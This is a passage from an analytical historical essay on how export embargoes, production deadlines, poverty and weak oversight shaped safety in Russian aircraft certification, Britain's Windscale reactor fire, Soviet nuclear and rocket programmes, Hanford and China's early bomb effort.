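The schedule has also slipped. In March 2026, the aviation regulator expected to certify both aircraft that year (Gertsen, 2026, *Regulator Gives Certification Dates for the MC-21, SJ-100 and Il-114-300*). By September, it expected to certify the MC-21 in mid-2027 (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Regulator Gives Certification Dates for the MC-21*). The head of Rostec, the state corporation behind both aircraft, expects deliveries of both to begin in the second half of 2027 (Ilyukhin, 2026, *Regulator Describes Certification Tests of the Superjet and MC-21*). Sanctions did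 not cause all of the delay, since the MC-21 had already been in development for years when they began.

Official progress figures are hard to compare. In June 2026, Argumenty i Fakty's *Manturov* (2026) reported that the MC-21's test programme was more than 40 percent complete. In October, the regulator said that 38 percent of the MC-21's certification tests and 79 percent of the SJ-100's were complete. In November, the MC-21 had completed more than 60 percent of its certification flights, according to Kommersant's *MC-21 Completes More Than 60% of Its Certification Flights* (2026). These percentages probably measure different things, since a programme can complete most of its flights before it finishes its other tests.

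The delays are some evidence that Russia has not abandoned certification. A flight operations specialist told RFE/RL that the manufacturer has had to repeat much of the testing and certification. The regulator could instead have approved the aircraft in 2026 based on tests with foreign parts. Individual systems are also still being certified. Rostec completed certification of the SJ-100's Russian avionics on December 4, 2026, according to AEX.RU's *Rostec Certifies Avionics for the SJ-100 With Russian Parts* (2026).

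But even with a lenient regulator, an aircraft can be late because the factory lacks engines or workers. The military has been drawing skilled workers away from industry. Stronger evidence would be a published record of failed tests and waived requirements, or approval by a foreign regulator. David Kaminski-Morrow, an editor at the trade publication Flightglobal, expects almost all sales to be in Russia. If he is right, the manufacturer has little reason to seek foreign approval, and it may never come.

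The regulator can also be stricter with new aircraft than with old ones. Boeing and Airbus jets still carry 90 percent of Russia's passengers, according to Euromaidan Press' *90% of Russian passenger traffic still flies on Boeing and Airbus*. Grounding every one that lacks approved parts would stop most air travel, while delaying the MC-21 takes no aircraft out of service. But the longer Russia waits for replacements, the more it has to rely on worn-out jets. In September 2026, it asked Vietnam to consider leasing it aircraft with their crews, according to Interfax's *Russian Transport Ministry suggests Vietnam consider transferring aircraft under "wet" leasing* (2026). That would add capacity without requiring Russia to approve a new aircraft early or keep another old one flying.

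## Britain's independent bomb and the Windscale fire

When Iran and Russia lost foreign suppliers, their governments could hide accidents and ignore critics, so it is hard to separate the effects of losing suppliers from the effects of politics. Britain after the Second World War helps to separate them because it was a democracy with a free press, and its closest ally cut it off.

British and American scientists had worked together on the first atomic bombs under an agreement of 1943, and the British government expected the partnership to continue. But Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which stopped even allies from receiving "restricted data" about atomic weapons and the production of the materials used in them. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

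The Act took effect on January 1, 1947. A week later, a small committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb. Prime Minister Clement Attlee later explained that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation and left Britain to face an enemy alone. Prestige mattered too, and Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin, annoyed at how his American counterpart had talked to him, wanted a bomb with a British flag on it.

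Ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium for bombs in December 1945, eight months before the Act became law, so the Act was not the only reason for the programme. Britain would probably have wanted its own bomb even with American help. But because of the Act, its engineers knew much less when they built the reactors than they would have with that help.

### What independence cost

Britain could barely afford the project. Factories shut for lack of coal in early 1947, and by August the country had spent most of the $5 billion it had borrowed from the United States and Canada. The Americans had paid for several routes to a bomb at once. Britain chose plutonium because its scientists estimated that a uranium enrichment plant would cost ten times as much for the same number of bombs.

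Between 1946 and 1952, the bomb project took about 11 percent of the budget of the Ministry of Supply, which ran it, according to the UK Defence Journal. Its total cost was slightly more than a sixth of the 1948 defence budget. Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, records that Parliament authorized £340 million for atomic energy in the five years to March 1958. That figure excludes some secret sums, the civil nuclear power programme, and industry's and universities' own spending. A British Academy chronology notes that in December 1951 Winston Churchill, newly back in office, was briefed on how Attlee's governments had concealed the bomb's cost from Parliament.

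Britain would probably have spent some of this money even with American help, so these totals don't measure the self-reliance premium. Nobody can calculate that premium, but one example shows part of it. In 1948 Walter Zinn, who directed an American nuclear laboratory, visited Britain and explained which way graphite expands when neutrons strike it. British engineers redid their calculations and found that their reactor design would not work. Construction had already begun, and they had to redesign the core and urgently order another 800 tons of graphite.

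### A cheaper reactor that seemed safer

Britain first planned to cool its reactors, then called piles, with water, as the Americans did at Hanford in Washington State. If such a reactor lost its water, the chain reaction would speed up just as the cooling failed, and the core might melt. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, told the British in 1946 that he would not be surprised to hear any morning that one had blown up. The Americans had therefore built theirs far from towns, but no site in England or Wales could have met the same distance requirements.

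Canada had plenty of empty land, and both the leading British scientists and the Americans favoured building the reactors there. The British government refused because it would have had to borrow more Canadian dollars and Canada would have owned the reactors. Ministers gave up a more remote site partly because they wanted full control. The McMahon Act did not require this choice.

Engineers then found that air could cool a small reactor if the aluminium cartridges holding the uranium had fins to shed heat. Christopher Hinton, who was responsible for building the plants, estimated that this would cut costs by 40 percent and save time. Air cooling also removed the danger of losing cooling water, so the cheaper design seemed safer too.

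But air cooling created another danger, because fans blew air through the hot core and out of a 400-foot chimney, with no containment building to hold in the products of a fire. In 1946 an engineer had proposed enclosing the core in a pressure vessel, which would have been safer. Hinton later asked to cool the second pile with pressurized gas, but ministers refused. The two piles at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, started up in October 1950 and June 1951.

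### The filters

Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell atomic research laboratory, worked out what would happen if fuel caught fire and the chimney spread the smoke. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee told Price not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price's concern still reached Harwell's director, John Cockcroft. On a visit to the United States, Cockcroft learned that uranium oxide particles had been found around an air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge, and he ordered filters for Windscale.

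By then builders had finished the first 70 feet of one chimney, so the filters had to go at the top. Workers hoisted up 200 tons of structural steel, as well as bricks and concrete, and engineers nicknamed the filters "Cockcroft's follies". Cockcroft was right to order them, but part of his reason was mistaken, because the particles at Oak Ridge later proved to have come from a chemical plant rather than the reactor.

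The filters also made the fans work harder, which cost about £3,000 a week in power. That is about £156,000 a year, or less than a quarter of 1 percent of average yearly spending on atomic energy in the mid-1950s. After the piles had run for some time without incident, Hinton proposed removing the filters. Windscale's general manager, Gethin Davey, objected, and the works committee agreed with him.

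Britain paid for the filters even though it was poor and in a hurry, perhaps because of Cockcroft's position. He had accepted the Harwell post on condition that he answered only to the minister and the ministry's top civil servant, so the engineers who had to meet the production schedule could not overrule him. However, faulty filters let some uranium oxide dust escape, and surveys in 1955 found it on the ground nearby. The dust came from thirteen fuel cartridges that had overshot the water channel meant to catch them and decayed in the hot air duct.

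### Stored heat and the demand for tritium

Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. British scientists knew of this effect, and the American physicist Edward Teller warned them in 1948 that such a burst might set fuel on fire. The British scientists judged the risk small compared with the dangers of water cooling.

In 1952, both piles heated up unexpectedly while shut down. Closing them would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years, so the operators kept them in use and began annealing the graphite, which meant shutting a pile down and heating the graphite gently to release its stored energy.

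The designers had not equipped the piles for annealing. When the assistant manager asked for enough thermometers to show temperatures throughout the core, headquarters could supply at most 66 for the graphite and 20 for the fuel, in a core with 3,440 fuel channels. Harwell's scientists attended the first two or three anneals, then left the work to the operators. Over time the operators doubled the amount of running between anneals, which interrupted production less often but let more energy build up.

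In March 1955, Churchill publicly committed Britain to building a hydrogen bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union then began discussing a test ban that might take effect in 1958. Britain needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, and had no time to build another reactor to make it, so the piles had to produce it from rods of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily.

The rods got thicker as demand rose. The first were half an inch thick. A later version was 0.65 inches thick and had a lead sleeve and two aluminium cans, but engineers feared that the lead would melt. In December 1956 they replaced it with a rod one inch thick in a single can. Per inch, the new rod held four times as much flammable metal as the first version and had less protection than the second.

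In 1950, Pile 1 needed more uranium than expected to sustain a chain reaction because the aluminium in its fuel cartridges absorbed too many neutrons. Workers clipped a sixteenth of an inch off a million of the cartridges' cooling fins, which helped the reaction but left less metal to carry heat away.

### The fire

On October 7, 1957, operators shut down Pile 1 for another anneal. The next morning most of the thermometers showed the core cooling, so the physicist on duty heated it a second time. Operators had also reheated the core in 1954 and 1955, but only after waiting a full day, until every reading was falling.

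On October 10, instruments in the chimney detected radioactivity. The staff suspected a burst cartridge and turned on fans to cool the core so they could look for it, but the fans also gave the fire more air. When they opened a channel that afternoon, the metal inside was glowing. The fire involved about 120 channels. Workers pushed out what fuel they could with steel rods and scaffolding poles. They also tried carbon dioxide from the newer Calder Hall reactors next door, but it had no effect. The next morning Davey's deputy, Tom Tuohy, had water pumped in, despite the risk of an explosion. He then switched off the fans, and the fire died down.

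According to McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, the fire released 1,800 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, three times an earlier estimate. This isotope collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer, especially in children who drink contaminated milk. The authorities banned local milk in the worst-affected area for about six weeks and poured roughly three million litres down drains.

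The filters caught an estimated 95 percent of the radioactive dust. They probably caught less of the iodine, since the fire released it in volatile forms, according to *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of how the element spreads.

### Estimates of the harm

One widely used estimate is that the fire caused about 190 cancers, 100 of them fatal. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports that a 2007 analysis of weather and contamination records doubled the estimated release and added several dozen cancers to the estimate. The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* gives the new total as up to 240 deaths, but that figure may include cancers that patients survived. Scientists calculated all these figures by multiplying estimated doses by an assumed risk, not by counting patients.

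McNally and colleagues counted thyroid cancers among 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated parts of Cumbria, the county around Windscale. Five people developed the disease between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the true rate could still have been as much as 56 percent higher than in the rest of the county, which would mean about four extra cases.

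The study is reassuring about the children who were most exposed, but it cannot disprove the national estimates. Almost 90 percent of the total thyroid dose went to people outside the part of Cumbria within 50 kilometres of Windscale. That share was spread so thinly across Britain and Europe that any extra cancers would be undetectable among the many with other causes.

### The inquiry and Macmillan's decision

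William Penney, who led the inquiry, also headed the weapons group that used Windscale's plutonium. The five-member team interviewed 37 people in ten days. It concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast. The heat had probably burst one or more fuel cans, and the exposed uranium had caught fire. The team could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first. It praised the staff's response to the fire but strongly criticized the organization and its equipment. Penney told an interviewer that November that both people and equipment had failed (Reuters, 1957).

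The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted to publish the whole report on the fire, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused. He thought the report was scrupulously honest, and critical enough to damage public confidence in the nuclear programme. He was also close to restoring the American partnership that the McMahon Act had ended. In *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998), Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, says that Macmillan marked every page of his copy in red. She took this as a sign of how much he worried about the American reaction, since the fire could have helped opponents of cooperation in Washington.

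The government instead published a milder account in November 1957 that blamed poor instruments and staff errors of judgement. Even Hinton, by then head of the electricity industry, could not see the original. It became public only in January 1988, and a journal later reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (Penney, 2017).

The embargo therefore gave Britain a reason to hide safety problems, because a country that hopes to regain access to foreign technology wants to look competent. But Britain had other reasons too, and governments with no such hope also kept nuclear accidents secret. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste until 1989, as IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* notes. Britain's openness still helped where public health was most at stake. Officials banned the milk within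 days, and Davey and other senior staff went to explain the accident to local farmers and miners.

In 1958, Britain and the United States agreed to resume sharing nuclear weapons technology. According to Barnaby, the Americans agreed largely because Britain had developed its own effective hydrogen bomb. The rush that made the piles more dangerous therefore helped end Britain's isolation. Nobody knows whether Congress would have objected if it had read Penney's report.

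### Deadline, money, ignorance or organization

The deadline best explains why Britain kept using reactors that had already behaved in ways their operators did not understand. Closing them in 1952 would have stopped the supply of plutonium. Soon after the fire, Britain also closed the undamaged Pile 2, as newer reactors were starting to make plutonium. The embargo helped create the deadline. The United States had tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, so a test ban threatened Britain's programme far more than America's.

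Cost mattered most at the design stage, when it was a reason to choose air cooling and limited Britain to one route to a bomb. It explains the fire itself less well, because by then the government was spending tens of millions of pounds a year on atomic energy and had kept the filters, the most expensive precaution, in place.

The McMahon Act contributed to the ignorance of graphite that made the piles dangerous. In this respect, Britain resembles a competitor in the race models that gets less safety from each unit of effort. But some warnings still reached Britain, since Zinn and Teller both visited after the Act took effect. American knowledge was also limited, and by 1946 problems with graphite had almost led the Americans to shut down Hanford's reactors. With full cooperation, Britain would probably have learned sooner how graphite behaves, but it might still have built reactors that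 needed annealing.

The embargo explains the organizational failures at Windscale less than it explains the other failures. According to Nuclear Engineering International, David Mosey, who spent 30 years in Canada's nuclear industry, found that nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for safety there. The only written guidance for the anneal was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. Better instructions would have cost almost nothing and required no American secrets. Arnold called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and thought it unjust to blame the operators.

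No outside regulator could order the Atomic Energy Authority to stop running the piles. After the fire, the government created an outside regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. Ronald Gausden, who was managing the piles when the fire broke out, joined it in 1960 and later became its chief inspector.

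## The Soviet nuclear and rocket programmes

The Soviet Union also built its bomb without American help, but its economy was much poorer than Britain's or America's, and it had no parliament or press that could question the programme. Few Soviet leaders knew what the country's weapons cost. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, later wrote that only two or three people had previously had access to figures on the military industry. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) quotes that remark and compares outsiders' estimates of total Soviet defence spending.

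### What the military cost

Estimates of Soviet military spending in 1980 range from 3 to 17 percent of gross national product (roughly the value of everything the country produced). A disputed document implies 27 percent.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% | Mostly pay and upkeep of the forces |
| Soviet government, on its 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% | Adds weapons and military research |
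| CIA | 94 | 15.2% | Counts weapons and troops, then multiplies by prices |
| William Lee, high estimate | 106 | 17.1% | Machinery output left over after civilian uses |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 107 | 17.3% | Official budget plus parts of other budget headings |
| Konoplev report | 165.6 | 26.7% | Purported secret Soviet document |

The official budget was so low because officials had moved weapons purchases and military research to civilian headings. The figure on the 1989 basis includes this spending but probably still understates the burden, because subsidies kept weapons cheap. A rouble spent by the defence ministry bought three to four times as much machinery as a rouble spent by a civilian buyer.

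The American estimates also have weaknesses. The CIA's figures depended on the prices it assigned to each tank and missile. In the 1970s the agency raised its estimate of defence spending in the first half of that decade from about 6 percent of GNP to between 11 and 13 percent, according to a press article in the CIA Reading Room. Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of its critics, subtracted one very large number from another, so a small error in either could badly distort his estimate. The percentages in the Konoplev report are suspiciously round, and Harrison gave the report 21 points out of 40 for authenticity.

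The CIA's range is at least consistent with the size of the two economies. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* discusses a puzzle: if the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and its military programmes were at least as large, the share of GNP it spent on defence should have been at least double the American share. The CIA later put Soviet programmes in 1983 at $235 billion and American ones at $204 billion. A programme 15 percent larger in an economy half the size implies a share 2.3 times as high. The United States spent 7 percent of its GNP on defence, so the Soviet share would be about 16 percent, close to the agency's estimate of 14.

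Even if the Soviet Union could have bought parts anywhere, it would have had to spend a far larger share of its income than the United States did to keep up, so most of this burden did not come from the extra cost of self-reliance.

### The price of copying the West

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Soviet ministries responded by using spies and front companies to get what they could not buy. A KGB officer code-named Farewell gave French intelligence the records of this effort, and the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) included figures from them.

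Soviet officials estimated that Western documents and equipment saved their military researchers about 1.4 billion roubles between 1976 and 1980. The 400 million saved in 1980 was less than 1 percent of defence spending that year, even on the government's own 1989 basis. The Pentagon claimed that the illegal exports it stopped in 1985 would have saved the Soviet military up to $12 billion over a decade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR most interested in getting equipment to detect US subs*. Spread evenly over the decade, the annual saving would be about half of 1 percent of the CIA's 1983 total for Soviet defence spending.

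These figures only partly measure what the embargo cost. The Soviet figure covers mainly salaries and other running costs, and it measures the money saved through theft rather than the money that still had to be spent. Spies and buyers fully or partly met only about a third of the ministries' requests each year. The Pentagon also wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to make the savings look large.

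The embargo probably hurt the Soviet Union more through lost time than through added expense. Soviet officials thought that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years in developing a radar. Without such help, engineers had to repeat work already done elsewhere, and even a stolen design could take years to copy. A study for Congress found that Soviet engineers took longer to copy an IBM computer than IBM had taken to develop it, according to *Gorbachev's Economy* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

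The controls also failed to stop the Soviet programme from acquiring restricted items. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, about 70 percent of the Western items it acquired were under export control, and the share was much the same in the late 1970s, when controls were looser, as in the early 1980s.

### First claim on supplies

Steel, machine tools and skilled workers were always scarce in the Soviet Union, so a factory could not get what it needed with money alone. *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1990) describes how planners met the military's needs first and then divided what remained among everyone else. If a weapons plant still ran short, the local Communist Party secretary could take supplies from a civilian factory. The Military-Industrial Commission, which ranked above the local secretaries, could make ministries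 deliver what they had promised.

Military spending left less for Soviet civilians. Private and public consumption together made up 56 percent of Soviet GNP, compared with 65 to 70 percent in other industrial countries, and defence took about 40 percent of the machinery industry's output. The Soviet system also made weapons plants careless about cost. Alexander cites an American intelligence estimate that the resources needed for Soviet weapons purchases had doubled in a decade, while the cost of the same weapons in the United States would have risen only about 15 percent.

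National poverty is therefore a weak explanation for a dangerous decision in a high-priority programme, since its managers could have had the steel if their superiors had wanted them to use it for safety. It better explains a dangerous decision at a civilian power station. The defence sector's protection from shortages also weakened over time. *The defence sector in the economy of a declining superpower* (Davis, 2002) found that between 1976 and 1985 defence plants suffered more of the shortages that civilian plants had always faced.

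### Mayak's river and its waste tank

No project had a higher priority than the plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals. A special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, oversaw it. The first reactor started in June 1948, and the plant produced the plutonium for the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949.

Green Left's *Mayak*, an article in an activist newspaper, dates the decision to release liquid waste into the River Techa to July 1947. If that is right, officials planned the dumping eleven months before the reactor started, rather than resorting to it in an emergency, and two years before CoCom existed. People in villages downstream drank from the river and developed radiation sickness.

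The alternative was to store the waste, and Mayak's managers knew how. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a scientific account by Akleyev and colleagues, which says the plant put large amounts of its most radioactive liquid into cooled metal tanks from its earliest days. Keeping the rest out of the river would have taken more tanks, and therefore more steel, concrete and building time. According to EBSCO's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion* (2024), the plant built a new storage facility in 1953, after people along the Techa had become ill. The country was still poor then, only a few years after its first bomb, but it could evidently afford the storage.

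The timing suggests haste more than poverty. In 1947 only the United States had the bomb, and each month spent building waste tanks might have delayed the Soviet one. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) reports that Moscow demanded more bombs in less time after the first Soviet test, and that 17,245 workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958. But this evidence is circumstantial. A memo comparing the cost of tanks with the harm to villagers would be much stronger evidence, though quite possibly nobody made that comparison.

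Stored radioactive waste was also dangerous because it produces heat. On September 29, 1957, a tank holding 70 to 80 tons of waste exploded. The cooling had failed, the water had boiled away, and the dry salts left behind had reached about 350°C. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, says the blast was comparable to 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT and threw off a concrete lid weighing about 160 tonnes.

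Accounts differ on what the staff knew. IChemE reports that they had maintained the cooling system poorly and left the fault unrepaired for a considerable time, while Rabl writes on the Environment & Society Portal that nobody had noticed the failure. The staff either accepted a known risk or had instruments or inspections that failed to detect the fault. In either case, keeping the cooling system working would have cost little compared with the plant, although radiation would have made repairs slow and dangerous.

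The race explains the dumping better than it explains the explosion. The Soviet Union had already had the bomb for eight years when the tank exploded, and taking one waste tank out of service for repairs would not have stopped the reactors. The fire at Windscale less than two weeks later was more clearly connected to a production deadline.

### A reactor without full containment

Soviet engineers developed the RBMK power reactor from their plutonium-production reactors. Fourteen 1,000-megawatt RBMKs entered service between 1973 and 1985 at four power stations, including Chernobyl, according to a 1986 Soviet report on the Laka Foundation's website.

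Most power reactors hold their fuel in a single thick steel vessel inside a strong, sealed containment building. The RBMK instead had more than 1,600 pressure tubes running through a block of graphite. Soviet industry could make the tubes in ordinary factories, whereas few plants could forge the large vessels. But the core was about 12 metres wide, with a tall refuelling machine above it, so a building strong enough to contain an accident would have been very large and expensive. The designers enclosed some of the pipework and left the top of the reactor under an ordinary roof.

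The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons under a deliberately misleading name, was responsible for the RBMK reactor design. The design's main attraction was that the country could build many reactors quickly without waiting for new forges. Cost and speed are therefore a plausible reason for leaving out full containment. Unlike the bomb programme, civilian electricity did not have priority for supplies, so it faced a real shortage.

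Soviet industry could meet a stricter standard when a customer insisted on it and could refuse to buy. In the 1970s Finland bought two Soviet reactors of another type, the VVER, and had them built with containments that used an American design. The VVER was smaller than the RBMK and easier to enclose, so little can be inferred from the Finnish reactors about the cost of containing an RBMK.

Lack of money cannot explain why Soviet officials kept reactor accidents secret. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post that appears to quote a book, counts at least 13 serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl and says that officials hid them even from the industry's managers and operators. In 1975, the core of an RBMK reactor at the Leningrad plant partly melted while operators were raising the power after a shutdown. Reporting the accident to the other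 plants would have cost almost nothing. It might have helped, because the RBMK was hardest to control at low power, and the Chernobyl reactor was running at low power when it exploded in April 1986.

Bureaucratic divisions made the secrecy worse. The weapons ministry ran the Leningrad plant, but the electricity ministry ran Chernobyl. Alexander says the boundaries between Soviet organizations were often harder to cross than those between unfriendly countries.

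Better communication might not have been enough. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the RBMK's control rods could briefly speed up the reaction instead of slowing it. The chief designer's organization told other plants about the problem and promised changes, but did not make them before 1986. After Chernobyl, engineers altered the rods and the fuel in the remaining reactors. These changes made the reactors more expensive to run but cost much less than containments would have, and the government could have paid for them in 1983.

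Soviet officials at first publicly blamed the Chernobyl accident mainly on the plant's operators. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who joined the nuclear regulator, told Nuclear Engineering International that the safety improvements suggested this explanation was false. If the operators alone had caused the accident, there would have been little need to change every RBMK reactor. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the International Atomic Energy Agency reconsidered the evidence and withdrew most of the earlier accusations that staff had broken rules.

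### The Moon rocket that nobody test-fired

The N1 was the Soviet rival to the Saturn V, the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon. Sergei Korolev, head of the largest Soviet rocket organization, won approval for a family of heavy rockets in 1960. But according to Smithsonian Magazine, the Soviet Union entered the Moon race more than three years after President Kennedy announced the American goal in May 1961.

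Cost was a concern from the start. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* reports that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was enthusiastic about Korolev's plans in June 1963 until he heard they would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. The whole Apollo programme cost the much richer United States about $25 billion.

The N1's first stage had 30 engines. If each had a 99 percent chance of working, the chance of all 30 working would be 74 percent. The rocket could fly with a few engines shut down, but only if a failing engine did not damage its neighbours or disturb their fuel supply. Engineers could have learned about such effects by firing the whole stage on a test stand, but they never did. All four launches between February 1969 and November 1972 failed.

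Popular histories give three reasons for the missing test:

- No stand at the launch site could hold the stage, and the schedule discouraged building one, according to Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025).
- Korolev gambled that tests of single engines would be enough, according to Bricks in Space, a hobby website.
- The engines had explosive valves that saved weight but could not reopen after closing, so the assembled cluster could not be fired before launch, according to New Space Economy.

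None of these is strong historical evidence, but the reasons are compatible. The valves would have made a test far more expensive, because engineers would have had to replace 30 engines afterwards, in addition to building the stand. They developed engines that could be fired more than once, but the government cancelled the N1 before it flew with them. More time and money would therefore have removed this obstacle to testing.

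Skipping the test saved little. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad in July 1969, and the next launch was almost two years later. None of the four rockets carried a crew, so skipping the test mainly put the programme's own property at risk. The N1's managers took that risk even though they could not easily replace what they lost, perhaps because the rocket would have lost most of its value if the Americans reached the Moon first.

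However, the race to the Moon cannot explain the last two launches, in 1971 and 1972. American astronauts had landed on July 20, 1969, but the Soviet engineers still launched without testing the whole first stage. By then they had built the programme without a test stand, and adding one would have meant asking for more money for a race the country had lost.

The American programme had the money for thorough testing. NASA fired the Saturn V's engines singly and in clusters for as long as they would burn in flight, and none of the 13 Saturn Vs it launched exploded. But NASA still worked in haste. In January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a great deal of flammable material.

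### Inspectors who could refuse the goods

Soviet weapons were often much better than Soviet consumer goods, partly because the army had its own inspectors in the factories. Central control therefore did not always make officials prefer output to quality. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, used formerly secret records from the late 1920s to the late 1940s to study how the army's inspectors worked.

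Every factory also had its own quality department, but it answered to the factory's director, who earned bonuses for quantity. At one arms factory, the head of quality control refused to pass defective goods without a written order. The director gave in, then dismissed him two months later. Civilian customers could do little about defective goods, because they could not switch suppliers and a lawsuit might anger the only one they had.

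The army's inspectors worked for the defence ministry, which paid them and forbade them to take rewards from the factories they inspected. They could enter any part of a factory at any hour, read its technical documents, refuse its products and, if necessary, halt production. In 1940 the inspectors and their employees numbered 20,281.

Soviet military inspectors often rejected what factories produced. During the first nine months of 1940, one munitions factory scrapped 2.74 percent of its shell cases itself, and the military inspector then scrapped another 10.5 percent. At two arms factories in 1946 and 1947, inspectors rejected more than 40 percent of output. In early 1934, a factory in Tula had to submit each carbine for inspection almost eight times on average.

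The inspectors were less strict when the army badly needed weapons. Only 7 percent of the tanks they accepted from one factory in 1942 were free of defects, compared with 49 percent in 1945. Urgency was only part of the cause, since workers had just assembled that factory from plants evacuated ahead of the German advance. But inspectors across the tank industry knew about the defects and still accepted 99 percent of the tanks presented to them in July 1943.

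Better quality also took more time. Factories often reported goods as finished when they would not be ready until the following month, and inspectors went along with it. In a related paper, Harrison and Markevich describe the result as a compromise that restored quality but reduced quantity. A state that wants careful work from a monopoly supplier may have to accept late deliveries.

Strict inspection was therefore possible under central control, but people with power chose what to inspect. The army wanted shells that fired and was less demanding about soldiers' boots. Its inspectors had no reason to protect villagers from a plutonium plant's waste. Before Chernobyl, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the nuclear regulator was powerless, so reactor operators had no equivalent of the army's inspectors to support them.

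Inspection also works badly when a test destroys the product. Markevich and Harrison give the example of ammunition, where an inspector can fire only a sample. The N1's engines posed the same problem. Engineers tested some engines from each batch and flew the others. These tests could reveal a badly made batch, but not how 30 engines would behave together.

### Hanford

The United States was richer than the Soviet Union, had a free press and faced no embargo, yet its plutonium plant at Hanford also polluted heavily. Its early reactors drew cooling water from the Columbia River and returned it radioactive. According to a later official reconstruction, the plant released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, most of it before 1948. The Windscale fire released roughly one-fifteenth as much.

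Waiting longer would have prevented most of the iodine release. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing used fuel for another 40 days before dissolving it cuts the amount by a factor of 32. Hanford's operators waited only weeks when the government urgently needed plutonium, because they lacked time rather than money. Emissions fell as they lengthened the wait and added filters.

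The rivalry with the Soviet Union also led directly to one radioactive release. In December 1949, three months after the United States detected the first Soviet test, Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. This experiment, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, apparently to help the air force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants.

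Racing can thus cause serious pollution without poverty, an embargo or a one-party state. But the damage at Mayak was worse in important ways. Hanford kept its most radioactive liquid in underground tanks from the beginning. Dozens of its 177 tanks have probably leaked, but none has exploded, as one did at Mayak. Hanford's workers also received much lower doses of radiation than Mayak's.

It is harder to say which Soviet disadvantage caused the difference. A richer country could build more waste tanks and better shielding. The Soviet government could also order people into danger more easily, and it was in more of a hurry while only the United States had the bomb. Geography also mattered, because the Columbia, one of North America's largest rivers, dilutes waste far more than the small Techa.

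Both governments were secretive about their plants. For decades, the American government hid Hanford's releases from people living downwind, but its secrecy was easier to break. In 1986, after local journalists and residents had pressed for the records, the government published about 19,000 pages of them, three years before the Soviet Union acknowledged the explosion at Mayak.

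## China's weapons programme after the Soviet withdrawal

While the Soviet Union was working around Western export controls, it also supplied much of what China needed to build a bomb. In October 1957 it promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles. According to the historians Shen and Xia, Khrushchev had first agreed to help China with nuclear energy because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a power struggle at home. But a crisis over Taiwan in 1958 alarmed him, and in June 1959 he withdrew the promise of the model bomb. By August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists working on China's nuclear weapons.

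### What China lost

A former Chinese vice-minister recalled that more than 1,000 Soviet specialists had worked in the nuclear ministry, though Russian sources put the number at 640. The specialists had helped choose sites, design plants, install equipment and train technicians. Moscow had always limited what they could share. They could explain only a bomb design from 1951, and the Soviet Union never passed on diffusion barrier technology, the porous membrane that a gaseous diffusion plant needs to enrich uranium.

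The Publishers Weekly review of *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai's standard history of the programme, says that Soviet help was critical at the start but that China did most of the work alone. China's self-reliance premium was therefore smaller than that of a country that started with nothing.

The Soviet withdrawal probably delayed China's first bomb by a few years at most. The two governments had planned to complete the main nuclear projects in 1959 or 1960, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. But the original schedule may have been optimistic. Soviet officials argued in 1959 that withholding the model bomb would do little harm, because China needed at least two more years to make the fuel for a bomb. After the break, China's nuclear ministry set a goal of having bombs in stock within eight years.

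### Continuing through a famine

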